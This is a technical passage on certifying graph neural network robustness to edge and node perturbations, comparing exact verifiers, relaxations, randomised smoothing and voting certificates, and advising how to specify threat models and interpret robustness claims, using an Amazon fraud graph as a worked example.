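A wrong "robust" verdict is harder to detect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RobLight is faster than GNNev. But they point out that methods based on mixed-integer programming (optimisation with some yes-or-no variables) can in principle produce a proof that a separate program can check. RobLight doesn't produce such a proof, so users have to trust its code.

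All three tools are limited to small networks. Lu and colleagues knew of no exact results for networks with more than four layers and 32 values per node in each hidden layer.

### Results for deletions combined with insertions

For graph classification, Lu and colleagues let the attacker add or remove the edge between any two nodes in an undirected graph. The networks again had four layers, and the time limit was 600 seconds. With sum aggregation and one rival class, RobLight solved all 1,128 MUTAG tasks in an average of 0.14 seconds. SCIP-MPNN solved 478, averaging 129 seconds. On ENZYMES, RobLight solved 3,385 of 3,600 tasks and SCIP-MPNN solved 672.

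The next table shows RobLight's results against all rival classes for two of the networks. MUTAG has 188 graphs and ENZYMES has 600:

| Global budget | Local budget | MUTAG (mean), solved | MUTAG (mean), robust | ENZYMES (sum), solved | ENZYMES (sum), robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 188 | 111 | 600 | 109 |
| 2 | 1 | 188 | 71 | 596 | 24 |
| 2 | 2 | 188 | 42 | 596 | 22 |
| 5 | 1 | 155 | 0 | 587 | 3 |
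| 5 | 2 | 187 | 0 | 590 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 188 | 0 | 587 | 1 |

On MUTAG, the local budget affected how many molecules were robust. With two flips in total, 71 molecules were robust if the flips could not share an atom, but only 42 if they could. Some of the attacks on MUTAG may produce impossible molecules. On ENZYMES, the local budget made almost no difference.

A stricter local budget can make verification harder. With B = 5, RobLight failed to solve 33 MUTAG tasks when the local budget was 1, but only one when it was 2 and none when it was 5. A local budget of 1 permits the fewest graphs but also the fewest successful attacks, so the program has to search longer to find one.

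### Why middling budgets can be hardest

GNNev's results on ENZYMES show the same pattern for the global budget. Liu and colleagues tested all 600 graphs with deletions only, sum aggregation, one rival class and a limit of 300 seconds:

| Global budget | Solved by GNNev | Of these, robust | Solved by SCIP-MPNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 582 | 572 |
| 2 | 495 | 399 | 491 |
| 5 | 152 | 43 | 35 |
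| 10 | 210 | 9 | 20 |
| 50 | 544 | 2 | 20 |

An average ENZYMES graph has 124 directed edges, so B = 1 allows only 125 graphs, and a verifier can rule out an attack quickly. B = 5 allows about 235 million. Some networks are robust at this budget but take a long search to verify, while others are vulnerable only to a few combinations of edge changes that are hard to find. At B = 50, the attacker can delete a large part of the graph and has many ways to change the prediction. The solver needs to find only one of them, and 542 of the 544 solved graphs were not robust.

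The hardest budget depends on the tool and the data. On MUTAG, SCIP-MPNN solved 188, 167, 106, 70 and 98 molecules at the same five budgets, but on ENZYMES the number it solved did not rise again at B = 50. On Cora, where a typical receptive field contains few edges, GNNev solved every node at every budget.

Unsolved tasks make the share of robust graphs very uncertain at intermediate budgets. At B = 10, GNNev found 9 robust graphs and 201 vulnerable ones, and left 390 undecided. From these results alone, the true share could be anything from 1.5% to 66.5%. Dividing 9 by the 210 solved graphs gives 4.3%, but this estimate is unreliable because vulnerable graphs are easier to solve at large budgets.

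### Testing only one rival class

SCIP-MPNN checks the predicted class against only one rival, the next class in the dataset's numbering. Liu and colleagues used the same rule when they compared GNNev with SCIP-MPNN. Checking one rival keeps the problem smaller but establishes a weaker property than robustness. On Cora, which has seven classes, a node can pass this test even if one deletion would move it to one of the five classes that the test leaves out. A "not robust" result is still valid, because the test has found an attack that changes the prediction.

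Lu and colleagues' results show how much the choice of test can matter. On ENZYMES, with B = 1 and both kinds of flip allowed, RobLight solved all 600 graphs under both tests. It found 354 robust against the one rival but only 109 against all five. On Cora with one deletion, the number found robust fell from 2,514 to 2,126. The two tests are the same when there are only two classes, as in MUTAG.

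On Cora at B = 10, testing every rival class cut RobLight's average time on vulnerable nodes from 1.58 to 0.06 seconds, because it could stop at an attack towards any class. The average on robust nodes rose from 0.38 to 1.02 seconds because it had more classes to rule out. These averages cover only nodes with the same verdict under both tests.

### Results for insertions alone

Liu and colleagues tested edge insertions for node classification on three-layer networks, considering all rival classes. GNNev solved every task on Cora, Amazon and Yelp within 300 seconds. On CiteSeer with max aggregation, it left 2 tasks unsolved at B = 1, 78 at B = 5 and 152 at B = 10. Max was also the slowest aggregation for deletions once B reached 5. They attribute this slowness to how Gurobi handles maximum constraints.

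Insertions look easier than deletions in these tests. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the small F, which includes only one missing edge into each node.

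## Relaxed, randomised and voting-based certificates

Exact tools handle only small networks, with about four layers at most. Larger networks or larger sets of permitted graphs require a compromise. A relaxation keeps the original network but computes only a lower bound on the worst-case margin. Randomised smoothing and voting replace the network's single prediction with a majority vote over its predictions on many altered copies of the graph. The vote is easier to analyse because each edge flip can shift it only by a limited amount.

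### Degree normalisation and deletions

In a graph convolutional network, the degree-dependent weight of the message between linked nodes i and j is

$$\hat{A}_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_i + 1)(d_j + 1)}}$$

Suppose both nodes have degree 3, so the weight is 0.25. If the attacker deletes a different edge at i, the weight rises to 0.289, and a second deletion raises it to 0.354. Each deletion removes one message and strengthens all the others that the node receives. The second deletion has a larger effect than the first, so a verifier can't add up the effects of single flips.

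Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations*, avoid part of this difficulty by treating the weights themselves as the unknowns. Their attacker can only delete edges, with a local budget q at every node and a global budget Q. Degrees can't increase, so the weight of an existing edge lies between 0 and

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_i - q + 1)(d_j - q + 1)}}$$

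With q = 2, the weight in the example lies between 0 and 0.5. Only seven values in this range can actually occur, but the relaxation also allows values in between, subject to further budget constraints on each row and on the whole matrix.

The margin still contains products of unknowns, because the second layer multiplies the weights by vectors that depend on them. The verifier therefore splits the problem into smaller and smaller parts and solves a linear program at each step to narrow the range that contains the minimum margin. Finding the exact minimum could take infinitely many steps, but only its sign matters. The node is robust if the lower bound rises above zero, but remains undecided if the upper bound falls below zero, because the weights that produce the negative value may not belong to any real graph.

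On Cora-ML, about 80% of runs stopped within 50 steps. Zügner and Günnemann report that the method certified up to twice as many nodes as a standard linear relaxation. Adversarial training did not seem to help. Only a training method they had designed in 2019 for attacks on features consistently increased the share of certified nodes.

They also interpret the deletion-only setting differently, assuming that the attacker has already inserted some edges and the defender sees only the resulting graph. If the inserted edges fit the budgets, the original graph is one of those the verifier can reach by deleting edges, so a certificate guarantees that the model would make the same prediction on it. Deletion-only certificates can therefore protect against past insertions, but not against edges added later.

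### Graph classification with both budgets

*Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks* (Jin, Shi and colleagues, 2020) studies networks with one hidden layer in which each node averages over itself and its neighbours. The margin of the whole graph is a sum with one term per node, and each term depends only on that node's edges. In a directed graph, the attacker can therefore consider each node separately and then divide the global budget among the nodes.

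Let a_i(k) be the lowest value that node i's term can take after exactly k flips. The lowest total for the first i nodes with j flips is

$$s_i(j) = \min_{0 \le k \le b_i} \left[\, s_{i-1}(j-k) + a_i(k) \,\right]$$

Suppose one flip at node 1 lowers the margin by 0.5 and two lower it by 2.5, while one flip at node 2 lowers it by 1 and two lower it by 1.2. With a global budget of 2, an attacker who chose the best single flip at each step would flip once at node 2 and once at node 1, lowering the margin by 1.5. The formula compares every division of the budget and so assigns both flips to node 1, which lowers the margin by 2.5. The result is exact even with a global budget because, in this one-layer network, unlike in the PageRank-based models, a flip at one node doesn't change how much flips at other nodes lower the margin.

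In an undirected graph, the attacker must flip both directions of an edge together, which links the nodes' choices again. Jin and colleagues then compute a lower bound instead. They let the attacker produce a directed graph but add a price to the margin for every difference between the two directions:

$$\sum_{i,j} \lambda_{ij}\,(A_{ij} - A_{ji})$$

The sum is zero for any undirected graph, whatever the multipliers. The minimum over directed graphs therefore can't exceed the true minimum over undirected ones, and the verifier searches for the multipliers that bring it as close as possible. For networks with ReLU, the verifier uses a convex envelope, the highest convex function that never exceeds the function it approximates, because convex functions are much easier to minimise.

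They also ran an attack on the ENZYMES protein graphs to measure how many the bounds left undecided. Almost none remained undecided when the network had no ReLU, and fewer than 20% did when it had one. With B = 20, the ReLU version took about one second per graph and rival class. It took 28 seconds on DD, where the median graph has 284 nodes, compared with 32 in ENZYMES. However, even the larger local budgets in these tests allowed no flips at about 40% of the nodes, which makes the graphs easier to certify.

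Local and global edge counts treat renumbered copies of a graph as different. *Certifying Robust Graph Classification under Orthogonal Gromov-Wasserstein Threats* (Jin, Yu and Zhang, 2022) replaces these counts with a measure of how much two graphs differ in structure.

### Passing a whole set through the network

Another kind of relaxation evaluates the network once on a set that contains every permitted graph. *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2024) does this with a verifier that accepts uncertain edges, which correspond to F, together with uncertain features. If every output in the resulting set gives the same class, the prediction is robust.

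The difficulty is keeping the set from growing too much. For example, an intermediate result may contain the product A(1 − A), where A is 1 if an uncertain edge is present and 0 otherwise. The true product is always 0, but a verifier that stores only a range for each factor multiplies [0, 1] by [0, 1] and gets [0, 1]. Polynomial zonotopes, which describe a set by polynomials in shared variables, record that both factors depend on the same edge. Writing A as (1 + x)/2, with x between −1 and 1, turns the product into (1 − x²)/4, which is never above 0.25. The resulting set is much tighter, though still too large because it includes fractional edges.

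The method's running time grows polynomially with the number of uncertain edges and features, whereas the number of possible graphs doubles with each uncertain edge. Ladner and colleagues report that on three datasets the method soon became faster than checking every graph, and that its output sets were tight. The method also handles several message-passing layers and any activation function that acts on each number separately.

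### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing starts with an ordinary network, the base model, and builds a new classifier from it. The smoothed model makes many copies of the graph, flips pairs at random in each one, runs the base model on all the copies and returns the most frequent class:

$$g(G) = \arg\max_y \Pr\left[f(\phi(G)) = y\right]$$

Here f is the base model, φ(G) is a random copy of G, and p* is the probability that f predicts the winning class on φ(G).

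An attacker who flips one pair changes the copies only slightly. Suppose the noise flips every pair with probability 0.3 and p* = 0.95. In copies of the clean graph, the attacked pair has its original status 70% of the time. In copies of the altered graph, it does so only 30% of the time. In the worst case, f predicts the winning class on all copies where the pair has its original status, because those become rarer after the attack. They account for 0.70 of the 0.95. The other 0.25 comes from copies where the pair has the opposite status, which become more common by a factor of 0.7/0.3. After the attack, the winning class therefore still has a probability of at least

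$$0.30 + 0.25 \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} = 0.88$$

This is above 0.5, so the class still wins. The same calculation for more flips gives:

| Flips by the attacker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed probability of the winning class | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

The certificate covers up to four flips. It uses only the outputs of the base model, so it works for a graph neural network of any type or depth.

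### Why sparse graphs need two flip rates

On a large sparse graph, no single flip rate works well. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) gives the example of Cora-ML, where a flip rate of just 1% adds 78,961 random edges. That is about 28 per node, compared with an average degree of 6, so random edges far outnumber real ones. A rate of 30% would add about 2.4 million. But low rates give weak guarantees. At 1%, certifying even one flip requires the base model to predict the same class on more than 99.5% of the noisy copies.

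A single rate can still be useful. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020) reports a certified accuracy of 0.49 on Cora for up to 15 added or deleted edges. Certified accuracy is the share of test items that the model classifies correctly and certifies at the given budget.

Bojchevski and colleagues instead use one rate, p₋, for deleting existing edges and another, p₊, for inserting missing ones. If p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.0001, the noise deletes 60% of Cora-ML's edges but adds only about 790. The certificate also has two radii, r_d for edges the attacker deletes and r_a for edges the attacker inserts.

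When p₊ is close to zero, the calculation is simple. If the attacker deletes r edges, the noise would have deleted all of them anyway with probability p₋^r. If the attacker inserts r edges, the noise removes them all with the same probability, which leaves an ordinary copy of the clean graph. The guaranteed probabilities of the winning class are approximately

$$1 - \frac{1 - p^*}{p_-^{\,r}} \;\;\text{for } r \text{ deletions}, \qquad p^*\, p_-^{\,r} \;\;\text{for } r \text{ insertions}$$

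With p* = 0.95, four deletions give 0.61 and five give 0.36. One insertion gives 0.57 and two give 0.34. The certificate therefore covers four deletions but only one insertion.

The method can also certify combinations of up to r_a insertions and r_d deletions. For an ordinary global budget B, it has to certify every combination with r_a + r_d = B. Each calculation divides the possible copies into r_a + r_d + 1 groups, however large the graph is. In earlier methods, the number of groups grew with the square of the input size, and the adjacency matrix has N² entries.

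### What a smoothed guarantee covers

Computing p* exactly is infeasible because it would require running the base model on every possible copy. The program instead draws a sample and computes a lower bound that is correct with probability 1 − α. If 1,000 copies all receive the same class and α = 0.001, the bound is about 0.993, which is too low to certify even one flip at a rate of 1%.

The certificate is therefore wrong with probability at most α. Certifying all 2,810 nodes of Cora-ML separately at α = 0.001 may produce up to about three invalid certificates on average. Exact verifiers and relaxations have no sampling error.

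The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model, not to the base model run on the original graph. Using the smoothed model means running the base model many times for each prediction and accepting whatever accuracy remains under the noise.

Plain smoothing also has no natural way to include F or local budgets. The noise affects all existing edges equally and all missing edges equally, so the certificate depends only on the number of insertions and deletions. Even if only 40 pairs are fragile, the certificate also covers attacks that flip other pairs, so it is valid but more pessimistic than necessary. Local budgets are harder to include because, as Jin and colleagues point out, it is difficult to design noise that reflects both local and global limits and then derive a certificate from it.

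Osselin, Kenlay and Dong (2023), in *Structure-Aware Robustness Certificates for Graph Classification*, offer a partial solution. They divide the pairs of nodes into disjoint groups in advance and use a different noise level for each group. The certificate has a separate radius for each group. In a social network, for example, one group could contain links between long-standing members and another links to new accounts. An evaluator could represent F in the same way by adding no noise to the fixed pairs, although the certificate would then cover no changes to them.

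Local budgets are harder to accommodate. In an undirected graph, each pair of nodes counts towards both nodes' budgets, so the nodes' sets of pairs overlap and can't serve as the groups. In a directed graph, each pair could belong to the group of the node its edge points to, but the number of combinations to check would grow rapidly with the number of nodes.

### Certificates for a shared budget

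*Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) assumes that the attacker must use one altered graph against all targets, instead of getting a fresh budget for each, and computes how many predictions are guaranteed to stay the same simultaneously.

Suppose five targets have receptive fields that don't overlap, and a separate certificate for each guarantees its prediction against up to two edge flips. Changing a prediction then takes at least three flips in its receptive field. With a global budget of nine flips, the separate certificates guarantee none of the predictions. But the attacker can change at most three of them, so the collective certificate guarantees that at least two stay the same, though it can't identify which two. When receptive fields overlap, one flip can help change several predictions, so the gain is smaller. The collective certificate therefore helps more in networks where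 each prediction depends on only a small part of the graph.

In one experiment, the average certified radius rose from 17.12 to 971.36. Much of the increase occurs because an attacker can't concentrate the same changes around every target, so it doesn't mean that a typical prediction survives 971 changes in its own neighbourhood.

The collective calculation also makes local budgets useful again, because it tracks where the attacker makes changes. In a test on Cora-ML, the certificates for single nodes came from smoothing and couldn't use local budgets. With the collective calculation and a global budget of 1,000 deletions, limiting the attacker to one deletion per node more than doubled the share of certified predictions.

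### Voting over groups of edges

The voting in Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *GNNCert*, involves no random noise. Their method divides the edges of a graph into T groups with a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same number. The input is the IDs of the two nodes, joined together:

$$\text{group}(u,v) = \left(H(\mathrm{ID}_u \oplus \mathrm{ID}_v) \bmod T\right) + 1$$

Each group forms a subgraph with all the nodes and their features but only some of the edges. The base model classifies every subgraph, and the final prediction is the class with the most votes. The attacker can't move an edge to another group because the hash depends only on the IDs. Each insertion or deletion therefore changes one subgraph and at most one vote. In an undirected graph, the hash has to take the two IDs in a fixed order, since the two directions of an edge could otherwise end up in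 different groups.

In the worst case, a flip takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. Let N_c be the number of votes for class c and l the winning class. If ties go to the class with the lower number, the prediction survives at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N_l - \max_{c \ne l}\left(N_c + \mathbb{1}[c < l]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

flips, where the bracketed 1 adds one vote for a rival that would win a tie. Suppose there are two classes and the winner leads by 21 votes to 9. The certificate covers six flips if the winner has the lower number and five otherwise. (The theorem in the paper gives six in both cases, but six changed votes lead to a 15–15 tie, which the other class can win.)

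The guarantee is deterministic, but the number of groups limits the budget. With the default of 30 groups, even a unanimous vote certifies a prediction against at most 15 edge flips. Using more groups raises this limit but leaves fewer edges in each subgraph. An average MUTAG molecule has 20 bonds, so at least ten of its 30 subgraphs have none, and the base model votes on those without any structural information. A certificate may therefore partly reflect a model that ignores bonds, although mutagenicity depends on them.

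Xia and colleagues tested GNNCert on eight datasets with budgets from 0 to 16 flips and plotted certified accuracy. GNNCert did better than three methods based on random copies in most cases. However, they apparently set the sparsity-aware method's deletion and addition rates both to 0.3. On a MUTAG molecule with 18 atoms, this deletes about six bonds and adds about 40, which defeats the purpose of having two rates, so GNNCert's advantage over that method is probably overstated.

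GNNCert is faster because it classifies 30 subgraphs, while the other methods classify 1,000 copies. Testing on MUTAG took 8 seconds, compared with 25 to 48 for the others. The smoothing methods can't simply use fewer copies, because their certified budgets fell significantly when Xia and colleagues limited them to 30.

The hash creates another weakness, because renumbering a molecule's atoms puts its bonds into different groups. This can change the vote even though the molecule is the same, and the certificate doesn't cover renumbering.

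Voting-based certificates can easily account for the fragile set F, although the experiments didn't do this. Several flips in the same group change at most one vote, so the evaluator can limit the number of changed votes by counting the groups that contain fragile pairs. If 40 fragile pairs fall into only four groups, the attacker can change at most four votes with any budget.

Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, extend voting to attackers who can change edges, nodes and features together, for both node and graph classification. Their method relies on nodes influencing each other only through messages. If all the edges that start at a node belong to one group, for example, the node can send messages in only one subgraph. An attacker who changes its features or outgoing edges can then influence other nodes' predictions only in that subgraph. Their guarantee also holds with certainty, and they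 report better results than earlier certified defences.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, apply the same approach to attacks on the training data. They report that the method tolerates up to 25 changed edges in node classification and 30 in graph classification. On Cora-ML, accuracy without an attack fell from 0.73 to 0.68 for a graph convolutional network. The number of groups again determines the trade-off between accuracy and the number of changes the vote can tolerate.

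### Certificates against new nodes

A budget for node injection usually limits how many nodes the attacker can add and how many edges each new node can have. Ordinary edge smoothing works poorly against node injection because a few new nodes can add many edges. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses noise that deletes whole nodes as well as single edges.

Suppose the noise deletes each node with probability 0.8 and each remaining edge with probability 0.5. A new node with five edges has no effect if the noise deletes either the node or all five edges, which happens with probability

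$$0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5^5 = 0.806$$

If p* = 0.95, the winning class keeps a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.806 = 0.77 after one injection. The bound is 0.62 with two new nodes and just below 0.5 with three, so this calculation certifies two new nodes with ten edges in total. With edge noise alone, the probability of removing all five edges is 0.03, and the same calculation couldn't certify even one new node. The disadvantage is that the base model has to classify the target with most of its real neighbours missing.

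GNNCert can also handle new nodes if the hash groups nodes instead of edges. On MUTAG, its certified accuracy was 59% when the attacker could add or delete one node and choose that node's edges freely.

*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who must use the same set of injected nodes against all targets at once. The attacker's choices form an optimisation problem with binary variables and quadratic constraints, which the paper relaxes to a linear program. On Citeseer, with injected nodes equal to 5% of the graph's size, the collective method certified 81.2% of predictions, compared with 0.0% when each prediction was certified separately. Solving the linear program took less than a minute.

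### Comparison of the methods

The methods differ in the attacker they cover, the certainty of the guarantee and the model to which it applies:

| Method | What the attacker may do | Kind of guarantee | Model it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear relaxation | Delete edges within global and local budgets | Certain if "robust", otherwise undecided | Original graph convolutional network |
| Price and envelope bounds | Insert and delete edges within global and local budgets | Certain if "robust", otherwise undecided | Original graph classifier |
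| Polynomial zonotopes | Change chosen uncertain edges and features | Certain if "robust", otherwise undecided | Original graph convolutional network |
| Sparsity-aware smoothing | Flip any pairs, with separate global budgets for insertions and deletions | Correct with probability 1 − α | Smoothed version of any network |
| Structure-aware smoothing | Flip pairs, with a separate budget for each predefined group | Correct with probability 1 − α | Smoothed version of any graph classifier |
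| Collective certificate | Use one budget, with optional local budgets, against all targets | Minimum number of unchanged predictions, as certain as the separate certificates | Same model as the separate certificates |
| Voting over edge groups | Flip any pairs within a global budget | Certain | Voting version of any graph classifier |
| Node and edge smoothing | Add a limited number of nodes with a limited number of edges each | Correct with probability 1 − α | Smoothed version of any node classifier |

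## Reporting a threat model and judging a robustness claim

The share of nodes that a paper calls robust can change a great deal with details of the test, such as whether it covers every rival class. Other people can interpret a result only if its authors state the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Direction | Deletions, insertions or both, and whether changing an undirected link counts as one flip or two |
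| Fragile edges F | The rule that produced F, its size and, if F is a random sample, how many pairs per node |
| Global budget B | The number of flips, even if the paper also gives a percentage, and whether each target gets a fresh budget |
| Local budgets b_v | The rule, which edges count at v, and how many nodes have a budget of zero |
| Targets | How many there are, how the authors chose them, and which nodes this excluded |
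| Rival classes | All of them, or one fixed class |
| Guarantee | Exact, incomplete or correct with probability 1 − α, and whether it applies to the original network or a smoothed or voting version |
| Time limit | Seconds per target and the processor, since a faster machine decides more cases in the same time |
| Outcome | The numbers of robust, vulnerable and undecided targets |

### What a fraudster controls

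The Amazon fraud graph shows why the entries for F and the budgets need thought. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*, built it from reviews of musical instruments. Of its 11,944 users, 9.5% are labelled fraudulent. A user is labelled fraudulent if less than 20% of the votes from other customers were "helpful", and benign if more than 80% were. Dou and colleagues confirm that, in the relation used for verification, an edge joins two users who have reviewed at least one product in common.

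They count 175,608 such links. Liu and colleagues list 351,216 edges, exactly twice as many, because they store each link in both directions. An attack found in their insertion test may therefore depend on a one-way link, which cannot exist if a link means a shared product.

The following specification is inferred from how the graph is built and is not a published result. Suppose investigators have traced ten accounts to one dishonest seller. The seller can post reviews from these accounts but can't change anyone else's reviews, so every link he can change has one of the ten accounts at one end or both. There are 10 × 11,934 + 45 = 119,385 such pairs of users, out of 71.3 million in the whole graph.

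A budget counted in edges can overstate or understate the seller's effort. A single review of a product with 200 earlier reviewers adds all 200 links at once, or 400 flips if each direction counts separately, so a budget of B = 5 rules it out. Yet the same budget lets him link an account to any five users, which might take five reviews of obscure products, or be impossible if those users reviewed only popular ones.

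### Filling in the template

Suppose the seller can post three new reviews in total and no product has more than 200 reviewers. The specification is valid for this threat only if it includes every graph that three reviews can produce.

One account could post all three reviews and gain 600 links, so each of the ten accounts needs a local budget of 600. Other users gain at most one link per review, so a budget of 3 is enough for them. The global budget has to be at least 603, because three of the seller's accounts could review the same product. Each would gain links to the product's 200 earlier reviewers, and the three accounts would also be linked to one another.

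| Item | Entry for the fraud graph |
|---|---|
| Direction | Insertions only; an undirected link counts as one flip |
| Fragile edges F | All missing links with at least one of the ten accounts at an end (fewer than 119,385) |
| Global budget B | 603, fresh for each target |
| Local budgets b_v | 600 at the ten accounts and 3 at all other users, counting every new link at v; no user has a budget of zero |
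| Targets | Those of the ten accounts that the model currently flags as fraudulent |
| Rival classes | "Genuine", the only other class |
| Guarantee | Exact, for the original network |
| Time limit | 300 seconds per target on one core of a named processor |
| Outcome | Numbers of robust, vulnerable and undecided accounts, to be added after the run |

If the seller can also delete reviews, F must include the ten accounts' existing links too, and the budgets must allow for deleted links.

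A certificate for this specification would cover any three reviews, but it would be hard to obtain because the budgets also allow the attacker to link an account to any 600 users. A "not robust" result counts against the model only if three reviews could produce the altered graph.

### What F and the budgets cannot express

Even with a separate cost for each edge, a specification can't require the 200 links of one review to appear together or not at all. Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, study an attacker much like the seller. He holds some fraudulent accounts and may take over normal ones. Linking two of his own accounts costs less than linking one of them to a hijacked normal account, and he can make at most K changes at each node. These costs are more realistic than equal ones, but they still add up edge by edge, so the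 specification can't assign a single cost to a review that adds 200 links.

Counting reviews instead takes only a few extra constraints. Let z_ap be 1 if account a posts a new review of product p, and let R_p be the set of existing reviewers of p. For a user u outside the ten accounts who has no link to a yet, let e_au be 1 if the link appears. Then

$$z_{ap} \le e_{au} \ \text{ for every } p \text{ with } u \in R_p, \qquad e_{au} \le \sum_{p\,:\,u \in R_p} z_{ap}, \qquad \sum_{a,p} z_{ap} \le 3$$

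The first condition requires the link to exist if a reviews any product that u has reviewed, and the second rules it out otherwise. Links between two of the seller's accounts need similar conditions. All of these conditions are linear, so a verifier that passes constraints to a solver could in principle include them, but doing so would extend the definition that Liu and colleagues use.

Counting reviews also makes small cases easy to check. With ten accounts and 1,000 products, there are at most 10,000 possible new reviews. An evaluator can run the network on all 10,000 resulting graphs and get an exact answer for a budget of one review without a verifier. Two reviews give about 50 million graphs and three give about 167 billion, so larger budgets would need a search method that doesn't try every graph.

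Deletions follow a different rule. If two users have both reviewed the same three products, their link remains until one of them has deleted all three reviews. Deleting one review may therefore remove many links or none.

A new review may also change the account's features. Each user has 25, and those that summarise the user's reviews change with every review. Liu and colleagues' definition can give each feature a range, but it can't make a feature's value depend on the links that the same review creates.

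The full dataset is harder still. Dou and colleagues define two more relations. One links users who gave the same star rating within a week, and the other links users whose review texts are among the 5% most similar. The shared-product links make up only 4% of the combined graph. Because the text relation depends on a ranking, a new review that closely copies another can push a different pair out of the top 5%. The seller could then remove a link between two honest users, which an F built around his ten accounts would miss.

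### Counting undecided cases

Suppose a verifier tests n cases, finds r robust and leaves u undecided. Since each undecided case could go either way, the true robust share lies between

$$\frac{r}{n} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{r+u}{n}$$

On MUTAG with B = 5 and deletions only, Liu and colleagues' verifier GNNev decided 148 of 188 molecules and found 4 of them robust. The other 40 are undecided, so the robust share for the property tested is between 4/188 = 2.1% and 44/188 = 23.4%. The true share could be anywhere in this range, which is not a confidence interval. If the cases are a sample from a larger graph, sampling error adds to the uncertainty.

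Results at other budgets can narrow the range. At B = 1, GNNev decided all 188 molecules and found only six robust. A larger budget can't make more molecules robust, so at most six can be robust at B = 5, which lowers the upper limit from 23.4% to 3.2%. Publishing the verdict for each case, as well as the totals, lets readers make more of these deductions. Each successful attack on an undecided case also lowers the upper limit.

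Dividing the number of robust cases by the number of decided cases can misstate the robust share, since the undecided cases are rarely typical. When Lu and colleagues tested insertions and deletions together on MUTAG, SCIP-MPNN found 5 robust cases among the 478 it decided, or 1.0%. RobLight decided all 1,128 cases and found 5.1% of them robust.

The error can also make a model look safer. For a max-aggregation network on Texas, a graph with 183 nodes, GNNev decided 127 nodes at B = 10 and found 99 of those robust, or 78%. RobLight left two nodes undecided, and its results put the true share of robust nodes between 70% and 71%.

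If a report must give a single number, it should give the end of the range less favourable to its claim. Someone who claims that a model is robust should count undecided cases as vulnerable, and someone who claims that it is fragile should count them as robust.

### Signs of a misleading claim

Some nodes may count as robust because the attacker could change few or none of their edges. If a paper ties b_v to the degree, as Bojchevski and Günnemann do, readers should work out which degrees get a budget of zero and how many nodes have them. Suppose 400 of 1,000 nodes have no budget and all 400 count as robust, along with 150 of the other 600. The paper can then report that 55% of nodes are robust, although only 25% of the nodes open to direct attack are. Another sign of this problem is a sharp drop in the share of robust nodes when the budget rule becomes slightly more generous.

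The choice of targets can have a similar effect. It usually appears in an appendix, as a limit on neighbourhood size or a number of targets well below the number of nodes. For example, Liu and colleagues' Amazon tests set a limit of 200 neighbourhood nodes, which excludes every user who shares a product with more than 200 others, including the accounts most exposed to popular products.

They also kept only users whom the model classified correctly, and drew 500 from each class where enough were available. Both choices are reasonable for comparing verifiers, but the resulting share of robust users doesn't describe the whole graph. If 60% of fraudulent and 90% of honest users were robust, a balanced sample would give 75%, while weighting the classes by their real sizes would give 87%. The fraud team needs to know what share of all fraudsters the model catches and would still catch under attack,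 which neither figure measures. If the model catches 80% of fraudsters and 70% of those are robust, that share is 56%.

Comparisons between tools are misleading when F differs. An average MUTAG molecule has about 40 directed edges, so an attacker limited to two deletions can produce about 820 graphs. If the attacker can instead flip any of the 153 undirected pairs in an 18-atom molecule, up to two flips can produce about 11,800 graphs. Liu and colleagues report times for deletions on MUTAG, while Lu and colleagues report times for flips of any pair. Lu and colleagues also use networks with one more layer and a time limit twice as long, so comparing the two sets of times gives little evidence of which tool is faster.

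A reader can often detect such a mismatch by comparing verdicts. Two exact verifiers that test the same network with the same F, budgets and rival classes must agree on every case that both decide. If two verifiers' verdicts conflict, either their specifications differ or one of the tools has an error.

A paper may test only deletions but describe its result as robustness to structural attacks. The title and abstract seldom reveal this, so readers need to check the experimental setup for F = E or a requirement that no entry of the adjacency matrix change from 0 to 1. A deletion-only test leaves out the main threat in fraud detection. Dou and colleagues describe fraudsters who hide by connecting to many honest users, for example by posting ordinary reviews, and each of these new links is an insertion. An accurate summary of a deletion-only result would be "robust to the removal of up to B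 existing edges".
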